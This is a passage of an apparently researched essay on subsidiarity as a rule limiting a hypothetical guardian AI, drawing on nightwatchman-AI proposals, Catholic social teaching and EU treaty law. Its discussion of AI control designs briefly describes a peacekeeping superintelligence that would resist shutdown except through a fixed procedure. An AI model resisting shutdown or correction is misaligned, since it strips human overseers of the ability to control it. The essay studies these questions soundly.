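# Subsidiarity as a rule for when a guardian AI may act, and the European Union's record of enforcing it

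## What is subsidiarity, and why consider it for a guardian AI?

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level of authority should act only where lower levels cannot adequately achieve the aim. It is an allocation rule, meaning that it decides which level acts on a given matter. The principle comes from Catholic social teaching and has been in the treaties of the European Union (EU) since the 1990s. There it helps determine what the EU does and what its 27 member states do for themselves.

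Suppose a village has a volunteer fire crew and the surrounding county has a professional brigade. Under subsidiarity, the brigade leaves a kitchen fire to the village crew if the crew can put it out, even if the brigade has newer engines and would finish ten minutes sooner. But if a warehouse full of solvents catches fire and the crew has no foam and too few hoses, the same principle requires the brigade to come. Letting the warehouse burn to respect the village's independence would be as bad a misunderstanding of subsidiarity as taking over every kitchen fire.

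The European Parliament's fact sheet *The principle of subsidiarity* describes the same two sides in the EU version. The principle protects the member states' ability to decide and act, and it authorises the Union to step in when member states cannot sufficiently achieve an objective and the Union can do better.

If only results counted, the county should probably have gone to the kitchen fire. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines whether theories of government still work when the governor far outthinks the governed. Drawing on the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal, Rost distinguishes two reasons for subsidiarity. The first, about allocation, is that authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. The second, about self-determination, is that communities have a claim to run what mainly affects them, because governing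 yourself is worth something even when somebody else would do it better. Being slightly quicker gives the county brigade at least a partial answer to the first reason but none to the second.

### Having a power, using it, and going too far

People easily confuse subsidiarity with conferral and proportionality, two related principles in the same article of the EU treaty. Under conferral, which comes first in Article 5 of the European Union's *Common Provisions*, the Union has only the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties, and every other power stays with them. Subsidiarity governs whether the Union should use a power it has. Proportionality governs how far it may go, so that neither the content nor the form of its action exceeds what the aim requires.

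Suppose the county's charter gives the brigade power over fires and floods and nothing else. Under the principle of conferral, the brigade must refuse a request to fix the village school's timetable, however badly the village is managing. Subsidiarity concerns whether the brigade should use a power it does have, as with the fires in the kitchen and the warehouse. Proportionality limits what it may do once it acts. At the warehouse it may close the street and pump the pond dry, but it may not disband the village crew and run the station itself from then on, because putting out a fire doesn't require that.

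The order of the questions matters. An authority that lacks the power to act never reaches the question of whether the village is coping, and one that should not have acted can't excuse itself by having acted gently. Some cases skip the middle question. In the fields that EU lawyers call exclusive competences, only the Union may legislate, so subsidiarity does not apply.

The EU's experience suggests that even a careful list of powers is not enough to limit an authority. EUR-Lex's *Implied powers*, an entry in the Union's official legal glossary, explains that the Union also holds powers that no treaty spells out, because they follow from its express powers or its objectives. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has recognised such powers several times. An authority's powers can therefore grow without anyone editing the list, which strengthens the case for subsidiarity as a second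 check on how it uses them.

### What a guardian AI would be

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, highly capable AI system that enforces a common framework, meaning a small set of shared rules, among self-governing communities. These communities can be states, regions or voluntary associations, and they are otherwise free to live as they like. Several people have sketched such a system, usually calling it a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only keeps the peace and protects rights.

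The most recent sketch is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay by the research group Forethought. In its scenario, humanity is spreading to other stars, and each settlement wants to set up its own kind of society. Forethought is happy with nearly all of this, but worries about the rare settlement that harms everyone else by burning up common resources in a race to grab territory, setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Punishing the culprit afterwards wouldn't work, because the neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years.

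Under Forethought's proposal, every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI. On arrival, the AI would stay powerful enough that nobody in the colony could overpower it. It would watch industrial build-up, audit how people use computing power, and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of itself on board. It would enforce a short universal code (respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, don't create astronomical suffering) and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. Legitimate authorities could update the code, for instance after a vote to add a prohibition. Forethought also suggests optional additions, such as enforcing contracts between distant stars and perhaps collecting taxes for public goods.

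Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could permanently block moral progress, while one that is too thin or too easy to change gives rogue actors a way around it. If every nightwatchman runs the same design, one bug endangers every colony, but varying the designs makes it more likely that one of them is flawed. The surveillance might also have to reach every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce the narrow code and nothing more.

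An earlier essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), describes an AI whose job is to keep the peace on Earth while countries adjust to very powerful AI. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that might overpower it. If Russia were preparing to invade Poland, the AI would first warn Russia that the attack would fail, and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. Ordinary states would still handle one-off murders. For unclear cases, the essay suggests something like a court, or instructing the AI to work out what a particular panel of people would agree on.

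Both essays deal mostly with conferral, listing what the guardian may do. Where something like subsidiarity comes in, the designers apply it once, in advance, leaving murders off the list because states can already deal with them. Under a real subsidiarity rule, the guardian would have to apply the test each time it considered acting. Suppose the framework gives it power over engineered pandemics, and one country runs a strict inspection service for its laboratories. Conferral would allow the guardian to act there, but under subsidiarity it could do so only if that country's inspectors couldn't do the job. Proportionality would then determine whether it could look into one suspicious freezer or take charge of all the country's biology.

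Asking each time whether a country's inspectors are good enough is useful because they may be excellent this year and gone after a coup. But if the guardian makes that judgment, it controls the rule that is supposed to restrain it.

### Rost's five conditions

The essays are sketches. Rost offers something closer to a definition, of what the paper calls "bounded superintelligent authority in multi-level governance". An arrangement counts only if it meets all five of these conditions:

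1. An artificial system holds a defined role in a structure with several levels of government, and its abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution across a broad range of matters that bear on governing.
2. A constitution limits the system's authority to a specified domain, such as resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks or checking that states comply with a treaty.
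3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated upward.
4. The constitution gives human institutions ways to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The arrangement must win fresh authorisation at regular intervals.

The definition excludes world government, unlimited authority and any replacement of democracy. It also assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate; if it doesn't, Rost considers the question of governance moot. Rost offers the definition as something exact enough to criticise, and does not claim that anyone could or should build such an AI.

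Neither nightwatchman quite meets this standard. Forethought wants a system that nobody in the colony can challenge. Its code can change and the AI might one day switch itself off, but no regular vote renews its mandate. The peacekeeping AI on Earth would resist shutdown except through a procedure fixed beforehand, which would probably need a consensus of the major powers. Shutdown would therefore be possible but difficult, and this AI's mandate has no renewal date either.

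The five conditions do not include subsidiarity. The specified domain and the reserved powers amount to conferral, and the override and the renewal are ways of taking power back. An AI could meet all five and still step in, within its domain, every time it could do slightly better than the people on the spot. Rost therefore tests for subsidiarity separately, asking whether lower levels have demonstrably failed to cope, whether the mandate is proportionate to that failure, and whether anything effective stops the mandate from growing (Rost expects strong pressure on it to grow).

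### Many small guardians instead of one

Some people would rather not have a single guardian. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, the notes for a talk at the AI company DeepMind, Tang (2025) proposes many local AI systems, each of which would serve one place or one group of people and would not try to manage others. Tang calls them Kami, after the spirits of particular rivers, forests and trees in the Japanese Shinto tradition.

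Tang thinks these limits would have to be built into software deliberately, through caps on resources, timers that permanently shut a system down, pacts against expansion, and a fresh democratic mandate for any change of scope. In the discussion under *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang presents these bounded systems, which do not try to maximise anything, as a guard against a single AI running everything.

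Tang rejects the idea of a bigger AI to rule over the Kami and relies on two principles, federation and subsidiarity, to keep them from fighting one another. Under federation, the systems agree on shared rules for dealing with each other, much as countries agree on trade law. Under Tang's version of subsidiarity, a national AI should leave the city's AI alone unless there is a problem "the city truly cannot solve on its own".

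This is an attractive picture, and it removes the single point of failure that troubles Forethought. But there is still a national AI above the city's, and someone still has to decide when the city cannot cope. Federation also works best among systems that want to keep the agreement. If one community and its AI began torturing their own members behind closed borders, the other Kami would have to either stand by or enforce the agreement together, and to enforce it they would need a rule about when to act. Both designs therefore need subsidiarity, whether to restrain a single powerful guardian or to divide responsibility among many at different levels.

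### Why look to the European Union?

No guardian AI exists, so nobody can check how one would behave under a subsidiarity rule. The EU has had such a rule for decades, and this report examines its record of enforcing it.

The European Commission proposes new laws. Two bodies then amend and adopt them, usually together: the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the European Parliament, which has 720 members and is the only EU institution that citizens elect directly. The European Council is a separate body in which national leaders meet regularly to set the Union's general direction. The European Parliament's *What do the EU institutions do?* warns against confusing either council with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is not part of the EU. The Court of Justice can annul a law after its adoption. National parliaments are not EU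 institutions, but they have a formal role in policing subsidiarity.

The EU is the main test case because of this policing. Many organisations say they leave decisions to the lowest capable level, but the EU wrote the principle into a binding treaty and then attached a protocol with procedures for enforcing it. Whoever proposes a law must justify it in a detailed statement, backed by figures wherever possible. National parliaments have eight weeks to object, and if enough of them do, the proposer must review the draft and give reasons for what it does next. A member state can challenge the finished law at the Court of Justice, on its own account or on behalf of its parliament. These procedures have produced a long public record of objections, replies and judgments.

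The EU is an easier test of subsidiarity than a guardian AI would be. Commission officials are generally no cleverer than the people in national ministries, and the governments that subsidiarity protects are represented by their own ministers when the Council votes. Rost, who uses the parliamentary procedure as a "natural test" of whether anyone can enforce subsidiarity, treats the gap in ability between the EU's levels as real but limited. With a guardian AI, the gap could be enormous. If courts and parliaments have struggled to enforce the rule even against their equals in ability, that should therefore count for much more than any success in Europe, which would be mild encouragement at best.

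## What did Catholic social teaching mean by subsidiarity?

The popes who developed subsidiarity wanted to protect families, parishes, guilds and unions from the modern state. On what is probably the better reading of their texts, a state that takes over a family's proper work wrongs the family even if it does the work well. Many people today, including plenty of Catholics, use the word for the more practical idea that a job should go to the lowest level that can do it competently. The two ideas usually give the same answer, but they can differ when the higher body is better at nearly everything, as a guardian AI presumably would be.

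### Before the word existed

Some writers trace the principle to Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist lawyer who published *Politica* in 1603. Althusius described a society built from below, in which families and guilds form cities, cities form provinces, and provinces form a commonwealth. American Reformer's *From Consociatio to Subsidiarity* presents this as anticipating the Catholic doctrine, because each association keeps its autonomy, passes specific powers upward by voluntary treaty, and relies on elected overseers called ephors to check the ruler. Calvinists already ran their churches in a similar way. Political Theology Network's *Subsidiarity from Below* reports that a synod at Emden in 1571 forbade any church to dominate another, and limited itself to matters that the congregations and their regional assemblies couldn't settle.

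This lineage is questionable because Althusius and the popes reached similar rules from opposite starting points. For Althusius, the higher body exists because the lower ones made it. The scholar Ken Endo, quoted by Jordan Ballor, describes the Catholic view as a hierarchy in which every part of society has its proper place, and in which the other parts belong under the state much as organs belong to a body. The difference matters in practice because members who created a higher body by treaty have an obvious claim to take their powers back.

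The general idea is also much older than either. In his book *Subsidiarity* (2025), Follesdal finds it in Mencius, a Confucian thinker of the fourth century BC. Mencius held that responsibility for people who couldn't look after themselves fell first to their families, then to the community, then to the ruler. The ruler had to keep granaries for those with nobody else to turn to, and could not tax families so heavily that they were unable to meet their responsibility.

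Two nineteenth-century Catholics came closer to the modern doctrine. Luigi Taparelli, an Italian Jesuit, argued in his 1840s treatise on natural law that a large society consists of smaller ones, each of which keeps its own unity and purpose while serving the whole. Wilhelm von Ketteler, the bishop of Mainz, wrote that the state had a "subsidiary right" over education. He accepted that the state could step in when parents neglected their children's schooling, but thought that using this right as an excuse to take over schooling would be tyranny.

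Pope Leo XIII brought this way of thinking into official teaching with *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical, or formal papal letter, on the misery of industrial workers. Leo rejected the socialist programme of abolishing private property and denied that governments could enter and control family life at will. But he also wanted public help for families in extreme need and defended workers' right to form associations. The letter contains most of the elements of subsidiarity but does not use the word.

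### Pius XI's formula of 1931

The classic statement came forty years later, in Pope Pius XI's encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931). The German Jesuit Oswald von Nell-Breuning did most of the drafting, and historians usually credit a fellow Jesuit, Gustav Gundlach, with the passage on subsidiarity. They were writing during the Depression, with communism established in Russia and Mussolini in power in Italy. Within weeks of the encyclical, Mussolini clearly violated subsidiarity by dissolving Italy's Catholic youth associations.

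Pius begins by arguing that "individualism" has destroyed the associations that once stood between the person and the government, leaving virtually only individuals and the State. He says this harms the State too, because it has taken on all the burdens the associations used to carry and is overwhelmed by them.

Pius states the principle in section 79. He concedes that, because conditions have changed, large associations must now do many things that small ones used to do. But he holds that it is still gravely wrong to take from individuals what they can accomplish by their own effort and give it to the community. He also calls it an injustice to assign to a higher association what lower ones can do. His reason is that social activity exists to help the members of society, and should "never destroy and absorb them".

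Pius's test is whether the lower body "can do" the task, not whether another body could do it better. In section 79 he objects to needless centralisation on moral grounds, calling it an injustice and a disturbance of right order. In section 80 he also more or less calls it wasteful.

In section 80, Pius gives a more practical reason for the State to leave less important matters to subordinate groups. He argues that such matters scatter its efforts, and that without them it will be freer and more powerful in the work that only it can do, which he lists as "directing, watching, urging, restraining".

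The other half of the principle is a duty to help. The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help, which also gives us "subsidy", according to Comment, a Christian magazine. An article in E-International Relations calls the duty to help positive and pairs it with a negative duty not to interfere needlessly. If a town's school is failing because it can't afford teachers, a state that does nothing out of respect for the town's independence has broken the positive duty. To fulfil it, the state should usually pay for the teachers rather than take over the school.

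Pius's own programme showed how easily this balance can be lost, because an authority can create a full set of intermediate bodies and still leave them nothing to decide. The encyclical called for the re-establishment of "Industries and Professions", bodies that would bring workers and employers together. Mussolini's regime already had somewhat similar corporations, but the state controlled them. Pius reported the fear that the Italian state was substituting itself for free activity instead of limiting itself to necessary help.

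### From the nation to the world

In 1931 the higher body that people worried about was the national state. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), Pope John XXIII extended the principle to a world authority. He argued that the world needs a public authority because some problems, such as global security, are too large for any national government. Nations would have to consent to this authority, since one that the powerful imposed by force would serve the powerful. Subsidiarity would govern its dealings with states just as it governs a state's dealings with families, so it would create conditions in which states could do their work rather than do the work for them. A guardian AI with a limited framework would be fairly close to this authority, with an AI in place of the human officials.

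John Paul II used the principle in the other direction, to criticise the welfare state. *Centesimus Annus* (1991) argued that it drained people's energies and multiplied public agencies that run on bureaucratic habit, when neighbours often understand a need better. John Paul allowed the state to stand in for other bodies in exceptional cases, but as briefly as possible. This requirement to hand the job back is an important addition to Pius's formula, which sets out when a higher body may take over but gives little guidance on when it must leave.

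In *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), written during the financial crisis, Benedict XVI again called for a world political authority, this time one with real power to secure compliance. He said it must respect subsidiarity, and he wanted several layers of global governance so that no single universal power could become tyrannical.

So popes have used subsidiarity to argue both for less government within a country and for more government above the national level. These positions are consistent, because a country may be able to care for its elderly but unable to stabilise the world's banks. But the principle alone doesn't determine how much central power is right.

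### What the Vatican says about AI

The Holy See's recent documents on AI use subsidiarity, but not to discuss a guardian AI. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, mentions the principle briefly. It says that every level of society is responsible for managing AI wisely, with subsidiarity as a guide. It also calls for responses at every level, from individual users and families upward, as the effects of particular applications become clearer, but it does not settle who should do what.

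Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). Leo mainly changes who counts as the higher authority. He argues that in the digital world, the large companies that control data, expertise and the terms of access to services have replaced the State at the highest level. Subsidiarity forbids them to impose their decisions from above "in an opaque and unilateral manner". Leo asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways to seek redress. He also wants States and international institutions to make the rules that give schools, associations and local communities a voice.

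This extension is sensible because if a company can decide which news a town reads, it hardly matters to the town that no constitution gave the company authority over it. Front Porch Republic's *Subsidiarity* (2026) accepts it and accuses technology companies of violating the principle.

Two of Leo's remarks about the companies also bear on a guardian AI. Leo wants communities to be able to make their own choices and corrections, and objects to "confining their role to mere oversight after the standards have been set elsewhere". A community that could only inspect a guardian's decisions, under a framework it had no part in writing, would be confined in this way. Leo also rejects the assumption that technical power automatically brings a right to govern. On that view, a guardian's superior ability may make it useful, but somebody still has to give it authority.

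### The function reading and the competence reading

On the function reading, each kind of community has its own work, and a higher body does wrong by taking that work away, even if it would do it better. An article in Comment describes the view of society behind this, in which individuals, families, businesses, the state and the church each pursue a good that belongs to their own level. Judging a family against a welfare office by results therefore misses much of what a family is for.

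On the competence reading, tasks go to the lowest level that can perform them competently. In *On the Political Economy of the Subsidiarity Principle*, the economist Christian Watrin says that political powers belong at the lowest possible level, and concludes that the principle favours federalism. CAPP-USA, an American Catholic lay organisation, applies the competence reading to AI policy in *Subsidiarity in the Age of AI*, giving each decision to the level nearest the people affected that can still decide responsibly. A hospital's ethics board would review its diagnostic AI, national governments would protect privacy and workers, and international bodies would deal with autonomous weapons. CAPP-USA admits that local bodies without expertise may simply defer to higher levels, and wants those levels to train and fund them.

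Both readings have some support in the popes' writings. Leo XIV writes in one paragraph that higher authorities should not take over the role of families and communities, and two paragraphs later that decisions belong at the closest possible level to the people involved.

Suppose a family, a town and a state disagree about who should teach a ten-year-old girl. Her parents want to teach her at home, in their own faith and language. The town wants her in its school, which will close if it loses many more children. The state wants every child in its programme, which gets better exam results than the parents or the town can.

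Under the function reading, forming a child's mind and character is primarily her parents' work. Leo XIV gives parents the "primary and inalienable right" to choose their children's education. Front Porch Republic goes further, holding that higher authorities should not be entrusted with intellectual formation at all, because people and their local communities can and should do it. The state's exam results therefore give it no claim on the girl, and neither does the town's shortage of pupils. The state should still pay for schools so that education doesn't depend on a family's money, and protect her if her parents neglect her. If her mother fell ill, the town might send a teacher until her mother recovered.

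The competence reading splits schooling into tasks. The parents can probably teach the girl to read and do arithmetic. The town can teach her chemistry because it has a laboratory, and only the state can run an examination that employers across the country recognise. If she still can't read at ten, teaching her to read becomes the town's task, and then the state's if the town also fails. The rule doesn't require anyone to return the task to the parents later, unless being closer to the girl counts in their favour again once they can do it.

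How far this differs from the function reading depends on the word "competently". If it means well enough, the girl stays at home for as long as she is learning, and the parents have little to complain about. If it means roughly as well as the best available teacher, the answer depends on exam results, and the parents lose more of their role every time the state's programme improves. Follesdal's *Survey Article* (1998), which did much to clarify the modern debate, uses a comparative definition. Lower units keep a task unless the centre would be more efficient or effective at it, which is quite different from Pius's test of what they "can do".

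An essay in American Affairs complains that subsidiarity has turned into a principle of efficiency. If tasks go to whichever low level delivers goods most cheaply, they will often go to a free market, which is not a community. I think the complaint is fair against the comparative version of subsidiarity, but not against a version that only requires the lower level to do the job well enough, which would protect a slow but adequate town school.

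### What could justify the principle?

Subsidiarity is popular partly because people can support it for different reasons. In a 1998 survey, Follesdal assessed five justifications for it and concluded that supporters had reached apparent consensus "only by obfuscation". The EU had recently put the principle into its treaties, where it calmed fears of centralisation, but supporters disagreed about what the political order was for, which units counted and who would apply the rule. A later paper by Follesdal, *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in International Law*, draws its five versions of subsidiarity from Althusius, the American Federalists, Leo XIII and others.

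Follesdal's 2025 book distinguishes six arguments for subsidiarity, based on immunity, non-domination, freedom, efficiency, perfectionist justice and legitimacy. They range roughly from arguments for protecting local units against interference to arguments for promoting the interests of the people inside them. The efficiency argument fits best with the competence reading. The Catholic argument is closest to perfectionist justice, which starts from an account of what makes a human life go well.

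Follesdal finds the shielding versions less convincing because they protect only against tyrants from outside the community. They also give no guidance on fairness between rich and poor communities. The person-promoting versions do better on both counts, but they protect local power less, since a community that mistreats its members loses part of its claim to be left alone. Even a good version gives no specific answer until someone specifies the objectives. A rule that a guardian AI may act only when communities can't achieve "the aim" can't be applied until its framework states the aim.

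In *Federalism and the Catholic Principle of Subsidiarity* (2015), David Golemboski objects to treating the Catholic principle as a theory of federalism, arguing that separating it from its theological foundations hides important features of it. Federalism divides power among territorial levels of government, while the Catholic principle also covers families, unions, parishes and universities. A state that handed all its power over schools to the towns could satisfy federalism but still violate the Catholic principle if the towns overrode the families and church schools within their borders.

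In *Subsidiarity*, Joseph Drew and Bligh Grant warn that decentralisation in local government can end in fiscal crisis and social dysfunction if it lacks subsidiarity's moral foundations. Michael Da Silva (2025), in *Subsidiarity, states, and intermediate groups*, defends a principle that applies both to states and to groups such as churches and universities. This wider scope suits a guardian AI, because the communities it guards would include voluntary associations as well as territories.

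The objection that the principle is merely European worries me least, given Mencius and the several African and Aztec examples that Follesdal collects. A more serious objection, from democratic theory, is that we could give a say to everybody a decision affects, instead of letting closeness or natural function decide who rules. Follesdal lists the constitutional theorist Nick Barber among those who use "subsidiarity" in this sense, and Trevor Latimer (2018) has also proposed a democratic reinterpretation. Defenders of the function reading can reply that being affected is too easy a qualification to meet. The girl's education affects her future employers and the neighbours who want the town school to stay open, but that doesn't make them her parents' equals in deciding it. The reply is much weaker when a town's factory poisons the river of the town downstream. The people downstream plainly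 deserve a say, even if the factory is called local business.

Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, sees a contradiction in how people now use the principle. They praise the ability of local bodies to make their own decisions, but rely on an outside theory to determine which decisions are theirs. A defender could reduce the problem by letting the local bodies help set the boundaries, but these bodies will sometimes disagree, as the parents, the town and the state did, and then somebody has to settle the dispute.

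Another difficulty with the function reading is that someone must decide what each community's functions are, and those who have done so have a mixed record. In *Quadragesimo Anno*, a few pages before the passage on subsidiarity, Pius XI writes that mothers should work primarily in the home or close to it. Defenders can reject that judgement and keep the principle by insisting, as the popes also do, that communities exist for the sake of the people in them. A family would then have a claim to its functions only while it served its members, including its daughters. But letting an outsider check whether a family serves its daughters gives that outsider considerable power over the family, and Ketteler's warning about the state and the schools applies to the outsider too.

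## What does Article 5 of the EU Treaty require?

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union makes subsidiarity a legal condition on most EU action. Where it applies, the EU may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim and the EU can achieve it better. This combines Pius XI's question of whether the lower body can do the job with the more modern question of who would do it best. The test is less demanding than it looks, because whoever proposes a law also describes its aim, and some descriptions guarantee that the law will meet both conditions.

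### How the principle entered EU law

In 1984 the European Parliament adopted a draft treaty for a European Union, largely the work of the Italian federalist Altiero Spinelli. The draft would have limited the Union to tasks it could carry out more effectively than the states could separately, especially tasks whose size or effects crossed borders. The states' governments never adopted it.

They did accept a narrower version in the Single European Act of 1986, which prepared the single market. Weber (2025), in *Legitime Ziele im Subsidiaritätsprinzip des Art. 5 Abs. 3 EUV*, identifies the Act's environmental clause as the only treaty rule on subsidiarity before the 1990s. The clause let the European Community, the EU's predecessor, act on the environment where it could attain the objectives better than individual states. A country whose rivers were already clean therefore had little ground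 to object if the Community could make them slightly cleaner.

Two camps with opposite hopes pressed for a general rule. The German Länder, the states that make up federal Germany, run their own schools and police, and feared that the federal government in Bonn would hand their powers to Brussels. They wanted Europe to protect its lower levels of government, as a good federation does. The British government disliked even the word "federal" and wanted to restrain Brussels. In the late 1980s Jacques Delors, the Catholic president of the Commission, took up subsidiarity to reassure both that a stronger Community need not take over all the powers of the governments below it.

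The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, put the general rule into Article 3b. Danish voters rejected the treaty that June. National leaders meeting in Edinburgh in December needed to show that the new Union's powers would be limited, and they agreed guidelines for applying Article 3b. In the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Joint Doorstep Interview with M Jacques Delors* (1992), the British prime minister, who chaired the summit, announced "important progress on subsidiarity".

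The European Council's *Conclusions of the Presidency* (1992) also list the fairly minor proposals that the Commission was prepared to give up. It had withdrawn a proposal for compulsory nutrition labels on food, was dropping plans to harmonise vehicle number plates and regulate gambling, and was considering withdrawing a proposal on the conditions in which zoos keep their animals.

In 1997 the governments turned much of the Edinburgh text into a protocol annexed to the Amsterdam Treaty, which gave the guidelines legal weight (Official Journal of the European Communities, *Protocol (No 30) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity*, 1997). A British minister, Doug Henderson, told the House of Commons that such protocols have the force of a treaty and that the Court of Justice can fully enforce them (Hansard, 1997). The Committee of the Regions (1999), in an opinion that the Bavarian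 premier Edmund Stoiber helped to draft, still expected subsidiarity to need a larger role than Amsterdam had given it.

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, gave Article 5 its present wording. It also replaced the Amsterdam protocol with *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality*, which sets up a system for monitoring compliance with subsidiarity and allows national parliaments to object to proposals.

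### The rule, clause by clause

Suppose the treaties give the EU a power, and the Commission proposes to use it to achieve some objective, O. Article 5(3) then works roughly like this. The EU may act if:

1. the field is not one of its exclusive competences; and
2. the member states cannot sufficiently achieve O; and
3. the EU can better achieve O because of the scale or effects of the action.

In an exclusive field, the EU may act without passing either the insufficiency test or the added-value test, but proportionality applies in every field. Article 5(3) permits the EU to act but never requires it to. It therefore omits half of the Catholic principle, the duty to help, and a state that is failing badly cannot use it to demand help.

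**Exclusive competence** is now the clearest part because the treaties list the fields it covers, including the customs union, trade policy and monetary policy for countries that use the euro. Before the Lisbon Treaty there was no such list, and the scholar A. G. Toth argued that the rules of the single market must be exclusive because only the Community could harmonise national laws. Lisbon made the single market a shared field instead, so subsidiarity applies to it.

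**The insufficiency test** leaves much more open, partly because Article 5(3) does not define how much the states must achieve for their action to count as sufficient. If national rules prevent 90 per cent of some kind of accident, the Article does not settle whether the states have done enough.

It is also unclear whether "cannot" covers a state that is able to achieve an aim but unwilling to. States often fail to achieve an aim because they have other priorities, oppose it, or profit from laxer rules than their neighbours. As Weber reads the test, the EU must in principle stay out if the states are able to achieve the aim, and the absence of national rules so far doesn't prove that the EU must step in. But Weber also expects unwillingness to be among the main causes of national failure. If unwillingness never counts, the EU can do nothing about a state that could stop polluting its neighbour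 but won't, and if it always counts, any state that considers a policy and rejects it is treated as unable to achieve it.

The phrase "by the Member States" in Article 5(3) doesn't settle what happens if 25 states manage well and two do not. The Edinburgh guidelines sensibly advised against extending a measure to unaffected states unless a treaty objective required it. It is also unclear whether the test counts what states could do together by signing an agreement outside the EU. Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, took up this question in June 2026. Francesco Maiani, a law professor interviewed in Courthouse News' *French bid to sink EU migration pact hits troubled waters*, says she compares EU action with states acting alone. This makes the test considerably easier for the EU to pass. Lisbon added wording to make clear that a state's efforts include those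 of its regions and local authorities.

**The added-value test** does not define "better", which could mean cheaper, faster, fairer or more thorough, or set how large the improvement must be. It also does not require weighing the improvement against the value of letting people govern themselves. But the improvement must come from the scale or effects of the action, so the EU could not pass the test merely by having cleverer officials than Belgium. This limit could matter more for a guardian AI than the rest of Article 5, because the AI's main advantage would be its ability.

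**The link between the two tests** is also loose. Maastricht's wording implied that if the states could not sufficiently achieve the objectives, the Community could "therefore" achieve them better. That doesn't follow, since the Community might be just as bad at achieving them. Lisbon replaced "therefore" with "but can rather", which avoids the bad inference but doesn't explain how the tests relate. Weber finds that EU institutions often argue only the test that suits them better.

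Finally, the EU may act "only if and in so far as" the states fall short. It may therefore be entitled to do only part of a job, such as collecting data on a disease while leaving treatment to national hospitals. Because subsidiarity can limit how far the EU acts, it overlaps with proportionality. The common summary, that subsidiarity governs whether to act and proportionality governs how far, is thus only approximate.

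### The guidelines that Lisbon dropped

The Amsterdam Protocol gave three guidelines for deciding whether a measure passed the subsidiarity test. The first was whether the issue had cross-border aspects that member states could not satisfactorily regulate. A factory poisoning a river that flows into another country has such aspects, while a badly run zoo has few because the condition of its cages hardly affects people abroad.

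The second guideline covered cases where national action, or a lack of Community action, would conflict with the treaty or significantly damage the states' interests. One of the protocol's examples was distorted competition. If one country lets its tanneries dump waste cheaply, tanneries elsewhere lose business, and their governments may feel pressure to lower their own standards.

The third was that Community action would bring clear benefits over national action because of its scale or effects. "Clear" is vague, but it would at least rule out a Community law whose advantage was barely visible.

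At Edinburgh the leaders had joined these guidelines with "and/or", so a proposal didn't need to satisfy all of them. The Amsterdam protocol listed them with no joining word, but elsewhere it required a measure to meet both aspects of subsidiarity, which would have made it harder to argue only the convenient one.

The Lisbon Treaty removed all this from the treaties, along with a passage that called subsidiarity a "dynamic concept". That passage allowed the Community to expand its action when circumstances required, and to restrict or stop it when it was no longer justified. This echoed John Paul II's demand that the state hand a job back, but it allowed the Community to do so without requiring it. The requirement to support claims of added value with evidence survived, and the Commission's assessment grid has since revived some of the old questions, though without treaty force.

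The states lost a published list of questions that they could have pressed the Court to answer one by one, but the loss was fairly modest. The cross-border guideline largely repeated the insufficiency test, since it covered only those aspects that the states couldn't regulate satisfactorily. The guideline on harm mentioned the states' interests only as a reason for the Community to act, and none of the three guidelines mentioned a state's interest in keeping its own way of doing things. The list also gave no guidance on how to describe the objective, which is where the worst problem lies.

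### Davies's objection

In *Subsidiarity: The wrong idea, in the wrong place, at the wrong time*, the legal scholar Gareth Davies (2006) argues that subsidiarity cannot protect the states because it takes the Community's goal for granted and only settles who should carry it out. States get "a right to employment in Community service" if they can show they are able to do the work, but no say in whether the goal justifies what they give up for it.

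This matters more because many of the EU's most important powers are defined by purpose, above all removing obstacles to trade and movement between countries, rather than by subject, such as fisheries or railways. Differences between national laws are themselves such obstacles. No state can remove these differences alone, so when that is the goal, the EU passes the subsidiarity test at once.

Davies deliberately chooses two examples that most people would think go much too far. A single European contract code would make it easier for a small firm to sign deals abroad, and a single high-school curriculum would make it easier for families to move. No state can create either for Europe by itself, so subsidiarity provides no convincing reason to refuse them. Davies adds that it wouldn't even provide a reason against making English the language of the whole EU.

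Davies traces the problem to subsidiarity's Catholic origins. The Church could let a priest decide how often the choir practised because nobody expected the priest to disagree about the Church's purpose. In the EU, both levels make laws, and their aims often conflict. This account describes Article 5(3) well, since the article does not include the idea that some work belongs to the lower level. It is a bit unfair to Pius XI, who thought that families and guilds had work of their own which the state should not absorb.

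### One law, two objectives

A hypothetical law on stepladders illustrates Davies's argument. Suppose the Commission proposes a detailed law specifying the width of the treads, the weight a ladder must hold and the design of the warning label. Suppose also that 25 member states already have decent rules and inspectors, and that ladders there rarely collapse. The other two have rules but hardly any inspectors.

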